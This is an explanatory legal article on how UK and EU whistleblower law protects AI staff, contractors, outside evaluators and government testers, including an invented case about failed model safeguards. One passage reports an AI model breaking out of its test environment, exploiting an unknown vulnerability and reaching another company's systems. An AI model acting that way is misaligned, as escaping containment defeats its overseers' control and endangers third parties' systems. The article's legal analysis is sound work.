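# Whistleblower protection for AI developers and auditors under UK and EU law

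## The two laws, and why AI staff need them

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower law mainly forbids an employer to punish that person for speaking, and gives them a legal claim if the employer does so anyway. In Great Britain the rules come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), which added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996; Northern Ireland has a parallel Order. In the European Union they come from Directive 2019/1937 on the protection of persons who report breaches of Union law (the Directive), which each member state implements through its own law. The British rules protect a worker who makes a "protected disclosure", and the Directive protects a "reporting person"; neither text makes "whistleblower" a legal category.

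Both laws cover people who build, test and deploy AI, although they were written with ferries, banks and tax files in mind. EU protection for reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies from 2 August 2026.

### What insiders see

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, try to get round its safeguards, and report the results to whoever decides on the release. People outside the company see only the product and what the company chooses to publish about it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped to create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. A government can also learn of those risks by requiring safety tests before release, outside audits, registration or incident reports. Most of these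 remain voluntary in the United States, the country Bullock and Arnold write about.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and it misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, but they call the illegality of the company's conduct highly uncertain. They also doubt that an employee sacked for reporting this to a government agency would have any remedy under American law.

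Something close to the hypothetical has since happened. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

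Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad whistleblower protection law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. British and EU law both deal with this by making the conditions for protection depend on who receives the information. The conditions are fairly easy to meet when a worker tells the employer or a regulator, but much stricter when the worker tells the press.

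### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements to stay silent. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. The terms would have barred them from criticising the company indefinitely, even using facts that were already public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and so put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. As Bullock and Arnold point out, that promise did not change the law. Another company could propose the same terms, and the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even where the lawsuit would fail.

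A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that "block us from voicing our concerns", and said that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

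Both complaints apply more to American law than to British law. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold judged California's general whistleblower statute to be the most important protection for staff at the leading AI companies, and it covers only reports that someone has broken the law. PIDA has always covered dangers to health and safety, even if no one has broken a rule. On contracts, the British government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, states that a term preventing a worker from making a whistleblowing disclosure is unenforceable. The rest of the contract still applies. A British employee who had signed OpenAI's terms could have reported a safety danger to the right regulator, but might have faced a claim for criticising the company's strategy in an interview.

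### PIDA: a right for workers

PIDA grew out of disasters that people had foreseen. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, and the inquiry found that staff had already warned about ships sailing with their bow doors open. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry found that workers had feared for their jobs if they raised safety problems that embarrassed management. The charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, campaigned for a statute. Richard Shepherd, a Conservative backbencher, introduced the bill with the Labour government's support, and the Act took effect in July 1999.

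Parliament made the protection an employment right. PIDA lets a whistleblower bring a claim before an employment tribunal, the court that hears workplace disputes. The whistleblower must establish each of the claim's several parts in turn. PIDA did not set up a whistleblowing authority or give anyone a general duty to investigate what whistleblowers report.

The claimant must be a "worker", a category that includes more than employees but not everyone who does work. The worker must have made a "qualifying disclosure", which means they reasonably believed that the information showed a listed kind of wrongdoing and that disclosing it was in the public interest. The *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* lists criminal offences, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health and safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, and the deliberate concealment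 of any of these. The wrongdoing may have already happened, be happening now or be likely to happen. A worker who was mistaken is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

A qualifying disclosure becomes a "protected disclosure" when the worker makes it to a recipient the law accepts and meets the conditions for that recipient. Accepted recipients include the employer and a "prescribed person", which is a regulator or other body that ministers have named in secondary legislation to receive disclosures about specified matters. An employer may not dismiss an employee, or subject any worker to a "detriment", for making a protected disclosure. A detriment is any disadvantage short of dismissal, such as a cut in hours or harassment by colleagues.

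PIDA requires much less of employers that have not retaliated against a whistleblower. According to the guidance, they have no legal duty to act on a disclosure, or even to have a whistleblowing policy. A manager who files a safety warning without acting on it has complied with PIDA, as long as they do not retaliate against the person who raised it.

### The Directive: breaches of EU rules, and channels to report them

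The European Commission proposed the Directive in April 2018, after the LuxLeaks and Panama Papers disclosures about tax and the Cambridge Analytica disclosures about personal data. Protection then varied greatly between member states. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the text in October 2019 and gave governments until 17 December 2021 to change their laws to comply.

PIDA lists types of wrongdoing, whereas the Directive protects people who report a "breach" of the EU rules it covers, meaning an act or omission that is unlawful under those rules or defeats their purpose. The rules span areas such as product safety, financial services, the environment, public health, consumer protection and data protection. Someone worried about an AI model must therefore connect the concern to one of these rules. If none applies, the Directive gives no protection, however serious the danger,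 and this is where the Right to Warn signatories' complaint about unregulated risks applies most directly in Europe. The words "defeats their purpose" widen the protection a little, because they cover conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but makes it ineffective.

Member states may also go further than the Directive requires, as Ireland has done. The Irish parliament based much of its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 on PIDA, including the list of wrongs, which covers danger to health and safety. It kept that list when it amended the Act in 2022 to implement the Directive.

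The Directive imposes far more duties on employers than PIDA does. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up internal reporting channels, acknowledge reports and follow them up. Each member state must also name external authorities to receive, acknowledge and follow up reports. An employer in Dublin can therefore break the law by ignoring a warning, even if it does not retaliate.

The UK did not have to implement the Directive and has not done so. It left the EU on 31 January 2020, and the transition period, during which EU law still applied there, ended on 31 December 2020, almost a year before the Directive's deadline. PIDA has kept its 1998 design with amendments, though ministers opened a consultation on whistleblowing law in October 2026 that runs until 8 January 2027.

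### AI regulation in the UK at the end of 2026

PIDA's list includes breach of a legal obligation, so how far the statute covers AI depends partly on what obligations AI developers have. In the UK, few of those obligations are specific to AI. The country has no general AI statute, and companies are subject to data protection, equality and consumer law and to the rules of their own sector. In January 2025 the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Nearly two years later, it has no timetable for a bill.

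On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after an inquiry that began in July 2025. The committee called the law "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators each handle part of the problem and none co-ordinates them, and it criticised how freely large developers can pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. It asked for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose.

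The human rights committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy. Two months later, on 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which came closer to a safety researcher's concerns. It identifies ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting, a power to stop, and protection for whistleblowers. These gaps make each other worse. If the law does not require a developer to show safety evidence before release, a worker who knows that the evidence is bad cannot report a breach of such a duty, and has to rely on another item on PIDA's list.

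The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government responded on 20 November and stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, an arrangement that the committee had found inadequate. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complains that no reply had come. The campaign group posted the letter on 1 December, but the signatories had written it on 17 November, before the reported response.

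Ministers have since made the order of their priorities clearer. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, still wrote to the chair of the business committee of "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before a national AI law. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would commit developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly, and would let independent experts check how they manage risks. Until such commitments bind companies, much of this information will reach the authorities only if a company volunteers it or an insider reports it.

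The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has given a commercial reason for waiting. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Some evidence supports this worry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no AI statute at the time, so a statute cannot have caused its delays, and the gap between the UK and the heavily regulated EU is four percentage points.

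A bill before Parliament could change this sooner. According to Smith, who opposes the move, the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. At the end of November the bill had not yet become law, and Burnham conceded that it does not fully address the wider problem. If it passes with such powers, a developer that defied a testing order would be breaching a legal obligation, and its staff could report that under PIDA.

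### An invented case

In this fictional case, an AI developer employs 600 people in London and 120 in Dublin. It has published a safety framework, a public commitment on how it will handle dangerous models. The framework sets a danger threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and forbids releasing any model above it without working safeguards.

The developer's newest model has crossed the threshold, and its safeguards fail in 30% of testers' attempts to get forbidden help. A determined user will try more than once. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 83% in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵) and 97% in ten. Management could reply that the safeguards stop most attempts and that the framework sets no numerical standard for "working". The model is due for release in the UK and the EU in three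 weeks.

Three people know the results. The first is a safety researcher in the London office, with a salary of £180,000 and £2 million of unvested equity. The researcher will own those shares only after more time in the job, so dismissal would put about eleven years' pay at risk. The second is an engineer in the Dublin office, who works under Irish law, which implements the Directive. The third is an evaluator at an outside testing firm hired by the developer. The developer cannot sack the evaluator, but it can stop sending the firm work.

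Nobody has yet suffered harm, and in the UK no AI statute forbids the release. Each of the three has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. Does the law protect a person in this position, and against whom? For the evaluator this is the hardest question of all.
2. Does the concern qualify? In London it must fit PIDA's list; in Dublin, a breach of covered EU rules or a wrong on Ireland's own list.
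3. Should the person raise it inside the company first, and with whom, given three weeks?
4. Which regulator can receive the report, and on what conditions?
5. When, if ever, may the person go to the press, and which confidential documents may they copy or hand over?
6. If the employer or the client hits back, what must the person prove, how quickly must they act, and what can a tribunal or court give them?

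## Who is protected: staff, contractors, outside auditors and government testers

PIDA clearly covers the London researcher, who has a contract of employment, works in Britain and needs no minimum length of service. Irish law also clearly covers the Dublin engineer. The evaluator's protection is much less certain, because PIDA gives people rights against their own employer, and the company with most reason to punish the evaluator is the developer, the employer's client.

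### Employees and workers

Section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines an employee as an individual who works, or used to work, under a contract of employment. The term "worker" also covers an individual who has agreed under another kind of contract to do work personally for the other party, unless that party is a client or customer of the individual's own profession or business. Lawyers call this second group "limb (b) workers", after the paragraph that defines them. If the employer ends the contract because of a protected disclosure, an employee claims unfair dismissal and a limb (b) worker claims for a detriment.

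Many people who test AI models work as contractors, and for them the exception for clients and customers usually matters most. A red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) who spends six months in a developer's team, under its managers and with its tools, is probably a worker. If the same person instead sells the service to five developers, sets the fees and hires assistants, they are probably running a business, and PIDA does not protect them. CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, lists freelancers as protected and the "genuinely self-employed" as unprotected. The label on a contract therefore settles little, and in *Uber v Aslam* (2021) the Supreme Court told tribunals to look at how the relationship works in practice rather than start from the written terms.

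A senior, well-paid part-owner of a firm can still be a worker. Krista Bates van Winkelhof, a partner in the law firm Clyde & Co, reported in 2010 that the managing partner of an associated firm in Tanzania had admitted paying bribes. Clyde & Co later expelled her. In *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the Supreme Court held that she was a worker, rejecting the firm's argument that a partner could not be one. She had to do the work herself, she could not offer her services to anyone else, and the firm was not her client. A partner in a small AI auditing partnership could rely on the same reasoning against the partnership.

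In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019) the Supreme Court read the definition of "worker" in section 230 as including judges. Claire Gilham, a district judge, had complained about the effects of court cuts, including a lack of secure courtrooms, and said she was bullied as a result. Judges hold a statutory office and have no contract for their work, so the ordinary meaning of section 230 excluded her. The court held that excluding judges breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and forbids discrimination in how people enjoy it.

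Other people without contracts can use *Gilham* to argue for protection. In *MacLennan v British Psychological Society* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the question of whether a charity trustee could rely on the same approach back to a tribunal. The answer could matter to AI companies whose boards include unpaid trustees. Pigott, writing in the *New Law Journal*, thinks courts could use human rights principles to extend the meaning of "worker", but that the cases also show the need for wider reform.

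### Applicants and former staff

The Court of Appeal refused to extend the definition to outside job applicants in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council*. Ms Sullivan applied unsuccessfully for posts at the council, then complained to it and wrote to her MP. Her disclosure concerned a member of the interview panel and, according to ICLR's *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), had no connection with the interview or with the employer. The council rejected her complaint and refused her the further review that its policy offered. She claimed that the refusal of a review was a detriment.

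The court dismissed her appeal on 3 April 2025. In the passage that Employment Cases Update's *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council [2025] EWCA Civ 379* (2025) reproduces, Lord Justice Lewis held that a job applicant is not in a "materially analogous position" to a worker or to an applicant for a health service post, whom special rules protect, and that any difference in treatment was objectively justified. Sullivan's facts were a weak test of the principle, since her disclosure had little to do with the job. But the court upheld the legislation itself, so an applicant with stronger facts would still have to overcome that ruling.

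Former staff are better protected. Section 230 includes people whose employment has ended, and in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that an ex-employee can claim for retaliation after leaving, such as the refusal of a reference. A disclosure made in one job can also protect a worker in the next. In *BP v Elstone* (2010) a consultant had raised safety concerns with BP while working for one of its contractors. After the contractor dismissed him, BP took him on directly but then declined to offer him more work. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that he could claim against BP.

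Together, these cases leave a gap in protection that matters in an industry with few employers. If the London researcher reports the failed safeguards and then applies to a second AI company, that company can lawfully refuse to hire the researcher because of the report, although it could not lawfully punish the researcher for it after hiring them. Protect says it has heard from whistleblowers through its advice line whom employers have in effect shut out of their profession.

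### The extended definition for whistleblowing

Parliament expected whistleblowers to come from outside the ordinary categories, and section 43K of the 1996 Act adds several groups for whistleblowing purposes only. Many of its paragraphs are about health service staff. Three parts of the text set out in *Extension of meaning of “worker” etc. for Part IVA* (2014) matter for AI:

- **Supplied workers.** Section 43K covers an individual whom a third person introduces or supplies to do the work, if the individual does not substantially set the terms of the engagement. This takes in a data labeller or red-teamer who comes to a developer through an agency.
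- **Off-site contractors.** For work done in a place that the customer does not control, the individual need not promise to do it "personally". A tester who works from home and may send a substitute can therefore qualify. The exception for clients and customers still applies.
- **Trainees.** People on work experience or training for employment count as workers, but not where a university or other educational establishment provides the training on its own course. A fellow whom a training programme places with a developer probably qualifies, whereas a doctoral student working only on the university's course does not.

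Section 43K also lets ministers change by order which individuals count as workers. They could use this power to add AI auditors without a new Act of Parliament. The power covers only individuals, so it could not give a testing firm rights of its own.

### The Directive's wider list

The Directive does not depend on a contract to do work. Article 4 covers people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach in a "work-related context", meaning current or past work activities through which they obtained the information and within which they could suffer retaliation. It then gives a minimum list:

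- employees and civil servants;
- self-employed people;
- shareholders, directors (including non-executives), volunteers and trainees, paid or not;
- anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers;
- former staff, for information they acquired while the relationship lasted;
- people whose work has yet to begin, for information they acquired during recruitment or negotiations.

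Sullivan would have had a stronger argument that she was a protected person under Irish law than under English law, but she would still have needed to report wrongdoing that the law covers. Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive covers job candidates only if they learn of the breach during recruitment, for example if an interview reveals that a developer plans to evade the AI Act. Someone who had already heard about the plan from a friend would not be covered as a candidate.

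Article 4 also extends the Directive's protection to people and companies that have reported nothing. It covers "facilitators", who confidentially help someone to report in a work-related context, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation through their own work. It also covers legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. Under PIDA, a claimant generally has to be a worker who made a disclosure. If the London researcher's colleague only helps to check the figures and management then denies them a promotion, the colleague has no clear claim under PIDA but would have one in Dublin.

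### The outside auditor under UK law

As an employee of the testing firm, the evaluator has full PIDA rights against it. If the firm sacks the evaluator for reporting the 30% failure rate, because it fears losing the developer's business, the evaluator can bring a claim. The firm might argue that it acted because of its client's demand, not the report. The case would then depend on the real reason for the dismissal.

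Two appeal decisions govern whether the evaluator could also sue the developer. Tascor, an agency, supplied a nurse named McTigue to a centre for victims of sexual assault run by a Bristol hospital trust. An employment judge rejected her claim against the trust, finding that she was not its worker, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed her appeal in 2016. Under the judgment (*McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust UKEAT/0354/15/JOJ*, Employment Cases Update), the end user is her "employer" for this purpose if it and the agency both substantially determined her terms.

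The Court of Appeal took the same view in *Day v Health Education England* (2017). Chris Day, a junior doctor, worked for a London hospital trust, while Health Education England arranged his training and placements. He said both had punished him for warning about staffing in intensive care. Lower tribunals held that he could not use section 43K against anyone else because he was already the trust's worker, and the section applies to a person "who is not a worker" under section 230. The Court of Appeal read those words as excluding only someone who is already a section 230 worker of the organisation they are suing, so one person can have two employers for whistleblowing purposes.

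To sue the developer, the evaluator would have to establish three things:

1. The evaluator works for the developer, and not merely for a firm that has the developer as a customer.
2. The testing firm supplied the evaluator to do that work.
3. The developer, alone or together with the firm, substantially determines the terms of the engagement in practice.

Whether an evaluator from a testing firm is protected against the developer will usually depend on how the firm runs its tests. An evaluator who spends three months in the developer's London office, keeps its hours, takes tasks from its safety team and can be sent away by its managers looks to be in much the same position as McTigue. If the evaluator instead stays at the testing firm, queries the model over the internet and writes a report that the firm sells to the developer, the firm has supplied a report rather than a person. The developer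 may insist on secure laptops and limit what the evaluator can see, but those conditions are probably not enough to make it an employer. Most cases between these two will be uncertain, because courts worked out the rules with nurses and doctors in mind. The *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* counts a plumber sent to clients' sites among the people whom the law protects, but protection against the plumbing firm would not by itself mean protection against the householder.

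As a result, an auditor who takes orders from the developer has a better claim against it than one who chooses the tests and works from separate premises. This is perverse, because outsiders have more reason to trust the second auditor's work.

Section 43K can sometimes protect self-employed auditors too. In *Keppel Seghers v Hinds* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that it covered a health and safety consultant who provided his services through his own company and an agency. An auditor who works through a one-person company could make the same argument if someone else in practice sets the terms of the work, but the argument fails if the auditor negotiates those terms as an independent business.

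The testing firm has no PIDA claim, because a "worker" must be an individual. If the evaluator reports the failed safeguards to a regulator, and the developer then cancels the firm's contract and cuts off its access to the model, the firm has only its contractual rights. English law generally lets a company use an express termination right for any reason, so if the contract allows cancellation on 30 days' notice, the firm can expect 30 days' fees. If the firm then makes the evaluator redundant for lack of work, the developer is still not liable to anyone under PIDA.

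Protection against confidentiality agreements has the same gap. The rule against gagging terms, section 43J of the 1996 Act, applies only to agreements between a worker and their employer. It does not cover an agreement between the developer and the testing firm, or one between the developer and the evaluator unless section 43K makes the developer the evaluator's employer.

The audit firm can partly fix this when it negotiates its contract. It could require the developer to promise not to end the contract, refuse to renew it or withdraw access because anyone at the firm made a protected disclosure. In England and Wales, the contract could also let individual evaluators enforce that promise under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. A large developer may respond by hiring a less demanding auditor.

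### The outside auditor under the Directive

If the same testing firm had worked for the Dublin office, both the evaluator and the firm would be in a stronger position under Irish law. Article 4 covers people who work for contractors, so nobody would need to show that the developer controlled the evaluator's terms. The protective measures also cover the firm, as a legal entity that the reporting person works for.

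The Directive also covers retaliation by clients. Article 19 lists early termination of a contract for goods or services, loss of business, and blacklisting through a formal or informal agreement across an industry. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, add denial of services and business boycotts against a company connected to the person who reported. Withdrawing access to a model because of the report fits "denial of services" well. If a single developer refuses to hire the firm again, without any agreement among developers, that is not blacklisting as Article 19 describes it, but it could still count as retaliation because the article's list is not exhaustive.

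Under section 13 of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, a person who suffers a detriment because they or someone else made a protected disclosure can directly sue whoever caused it. The defendant need not be the claimant's employer. On that wording, the evaluator could sue the developer, and the firm would have a good argument that it could too. Other member states have implemented the Directive differently, so a firm auditing in Paris or Berlin would have to check the national statute.

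Under the Directive, a reporting person must be a human being. If the testing firm sends its findings to a regulator in its own name and no individual makes a report, the developer can argue that the firm is unprotected because there is no reporting person from whom its protection could derive. A firm that expects retaliation would be safer having a named evaluator make or join the report.

### Government testers and official secrets

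The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. Section 191 of the 1996 Act applies PIDA to Crown employment, so they have much the same protection as company staff. A minister confirmed in a February 2026 answer that the Act covers public sector workers (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). The *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* says that a department's workers can also make a disclosure to a minister, an option private staff lack.

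Section 193 removes PIDA's protection from anyone who works for MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and section 192 excludes the armed forces. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so an official who tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks there would have no PIDA claim, but one who runs the same test at the AI Security Institute would. The Institute's official could still lose an unfair dismissal case, because a tribunal must reject the claim if the employer shows that it acted to safeguard national security.

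Under section 43B(3) of the 1996 Act, no worker's disclosure qualifies for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. The section does not require a conviction, so a tribunal may have to decide for itself whether the disclosure was a crime.

For officials the main danger is the Official Secrets Act 1989. It applies to Crown servants and also to "government contractors", including people who provide services to a minister's department. An outside evaluator whom the AI Security Institute hires is therefore subject to it, whereas an evaluator whom only the developer hires normally is not. The Act does not cover everything an official learns at work. It makes it an offence to disclose certain classes of information without lawful authority, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison. Three of the classes bear on AI testing:

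- **Security and intelligence.** A Crown servant or contractor commits an offence if the disclosure is damaging. Members of the intelligence services, and anyone whom a minister has notified in writing that the stricter rule applies to them, commit one even if it does no damage.
- **International relations.** The Act covers damaging disclosures about relations with other states, including confidential information that another government has supplied, such as test results shared by an American agency.
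- **Crime.** The Act covers information whose disclosure leads to an offence or is likely to do so. A working method for making a model plan a cyberattack could come under this heading.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no general public interest defence. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that the public needed to know what they contained. The House of Lords held in 2002 that this was not a defence to the offences he faced. It also found the Act compatible with freedom of expression, partly because he could have raised his concerns with senior officials or sought permission to publish.

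If an official who tests models at the AI Security Institute tells a manager that a model's safeguards fail in 30% of attempts, that is part of the official's duty, and PIDA protects the disclosure. If the official gives a newspaper the prompts that defeat the safeguards, the disclosure may be a crime, in which case PIDA does not protect it, however serious the danger. Giving the newspaper only the failure rate may not breach the Official Secrets Act, but the official would still have to meet PIDA's strict conditions for going to the press and would probably be breaking civil service rules on confidentiality.

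The Directive covers civil servants, but it leaves national security to the member states and does not override their laws on classified information. A tester at a national regulator in the EU may therefore face the same kind of obstacle as one in London. Staff of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, work under the EU's own Staff Regulations, which have separate rules on reporting wrongdoing.

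### Staff abroad and foreign parent companies

Many AI developers with offices in London have American parent companies, and their staff may move between countries or work remotely. The 1996 Act contains no general rule on how far abroad its protection reaches, so courts have supplied one. In *Lawson v Serco* (2006) the House of Lords held that the right to claim unfair dismissal normally belongs to people who work in Great Britain, and only exceptionally to those who work abroad. In *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012) the Supreme Court stated the test more generally, requiring the employment to have a sufficiently strong connection with Great Britain and with British employment law. The court held that Ravat, who lived in Preston and spent alternate 28-day periods in Libya, could claim.

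Courts apply the same approach to whistleblowers. Bates van Winkelhof worked partly in Tanzania, but the Court of Appeal found in 2012 that her connection with Britain was strong enough. In *Lodge v Dignity and Choice in Dying* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed a whistleblowing claim to proceed from an employee who had moved from London to Melbourne and continued to work remotely for her London employer. An engineer whom a London developer sends to San Francisco for four months would probably keep PIDA's protection. An engineer hired by the American parent to work in California would almost certainly not have it, even if the model they test belongs to the London subsidiary.

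A clause choosing Californian law does not remove these rights, because section 204 makes the contract's governing law irrelevant. PIDA also covers wrongdoing anywhere in the world, so a London employee can report a release that would harm people only in Brazil.

A different difficulty arises when a foreign parent, rather than the British subsidiary, controls the employee's shares. If an American parent had granted the London researcher's £2 million of equity, it could also cancel the award. The researcher would then have to show that the employer was responsible for the cancellation, or that the parent acted as the employer's agent and with its authority. Anyone deciding whether to report would therefore benefit from finding out which company granted the shares.

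In the EU, each member state's implementing law determines who can claim. The Rome I Regulation, which decides the law that governs a contract, prevents an employer from using a choice of foreign law to deprive employees of the mandatory protection of the country where they habitually work. The Dublin engineer therefore keeps Irish protection even with a contract under Californian law. The London researcher normally cannot claim Irish protection, even after reporting to a European authority, because the employment relationship is still British. A claim against the London employer will rest on PIDA.

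### Proposals to widen UK protection

The government is consulting on two sets of changes until 8 January 2027. The first consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), opened on 14 October and covers employment status in general. It proposes putting less weight on whether a person must do the work personally. Osborne Clarke's *Employment status* explains that a person could then be a worker because they provide services personally, because they are under significant direction or control, or both. In a tribunal, the business would have to prove that a claimant is not a worker. PIDA builds on the section 230 definition of a worker, so widening that definition would ordinarily widen whistleblowing protection too.

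These changes would help contract red-teamers whose agreements call them self-employed even though a developer controls their daily work. They would do little for independent auditors who run their own business and have the developer as a client, since those auditors could remain self-employed. Ministers are also exploring wider protection against blacklisting for the self-employed, and protection for those who act on serious and imminent danger in the workplace. Britain's existing blacklisting rules concern trade union membership and activity, so wider protection might not cover whistleblowing. A model that could help a stranger attack a power grid is also unlikely to count as a workplace danger. The government has given no date for any of these changes.

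The other consultation, on whistleblowing, covers whether to protect additional groups, according to Osborne Clarke's *Resolving disputes enforcement*, so it could lead to direct protection for auditors. In a Commons debate reported by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister acknowledged calls to protect the self-employed, non-executive directors and charity trustees.

Adding self-employed auditors to the list of workers would still leave the evaluator without a sure claim against the developer, because the evaluator is already a worker, but for a different company. A more useful idea is to replace "employer" with a "relevant person", which, depending on the drafting, could let an individual sue whichever organisation retaliated. *Appendices A to K* lists this among the suggestions recorded for the Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing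 framework in Great Britain*, a study that Grant Thornton carried out for the government in 2023. The same list includes better protection for UK whistleblowers overseas and a contrary suggestion to limit any extension. There is a case for limits, since a developer must be able to drop a careless auditor without defending a whistleblowing claim every time. Irish law already allows claims against people other than the employer. In those claims, following Article 21(5) of the Directive, it presumes that harm suffered after a report was retaliation unless the defendant proves that it had duly justified grounds, so a developer in Dublin that drops a careless auditor needs evidence of the carelessness.

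### Who can claim under each law

The table covers only a person's status. To be protected, the person must also take a qualifying concern to a recipient the law accepts. Unless otherwise noted, the entries in the Directive column are for people to whom a member state's national law applies.

| Role | PIDA (Great Britain) | The Directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| **London safety researcher** (employee) | Yes, against the developer | Normally no, because the researcher works in the UK |
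| **Dublin engineer** (employee) | Normally no, because the engineer works in Ireland | Yes, under Irish law |
| **Evaluator** at the outside testing firm | Yes against the firm; against the developer only if the firm supplied the evaluator to work for it and it substantially set the terms | Yes |
| The testing firm itself | No; contract law only | Yes, if connected with an individual who reports |
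| Contractor working inside one developer's team | Probably, as a worker | Yes |
| Self-employed auditor with several clients | Usually no | Yes |
| Agency worker | Yes; possibly against both the agency and the developer | Yes |
| Former employee | Yes | Yes, for information acquired in the job |
| Outside job applicant | No, except for certain health service posts | Yes, for information acquired during recruitment |
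| Non-executive director, shareholder or volunteer | Usually no, on that basis alone | Yes |
| Colleague who only helps the whistleblower | No clear claim | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute official | Yes, unless making the disclosure is a crime | Normally no; civil servants in the EU are covered, subject to secrecy and national security laws |
| MI5, MI6 or GCHQ employee | No | Normally no; member states decide for their own services |
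| Employee working abroad | Only with a strong enough connection to Great Britain | Depends on the member state's law |

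## What can be reported under UK law

The London researcher can use PIDA only for certain kinds of report. Section 43B of the 1996 Act sets the test for a qualifying disclosure. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* (2020), Mr Justice Linden worked through it as five questions:

1. Did the worker disclose information?
2. Did the worker believe that the disclosure was in the public interest?
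3. Was that belief reasonable?
4. Did the worker believe that the information tended to show at least one of the listed wrongs?
5. Was that belief reasonable?

The worker has to prove all five. Parliament added sexual harassment to the list of wrongs from 6 April 2026, though McGlone thinks reports of it probably qualified already (*Whistleblowing Protections For Sexual Harassment From 6 April 2026*, 2026). For an unsafe AI model, the relevant wrongs are danger to health or safety, breach of a legal obligation, crime, and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

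### Information and allegation

In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal distinguished information from allegations. A nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles are lying about gives information, while one who says only "You are not complying with health and safety requirements" makes an allegation. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement can be both, rejecting some lawyers' reading of the earlier case. A disclosure needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing a listed wrong, and the setting can supply some of that content. The nurse's allegation would therefore be enough if the nurse made it while showing the manager the needles on the ward.

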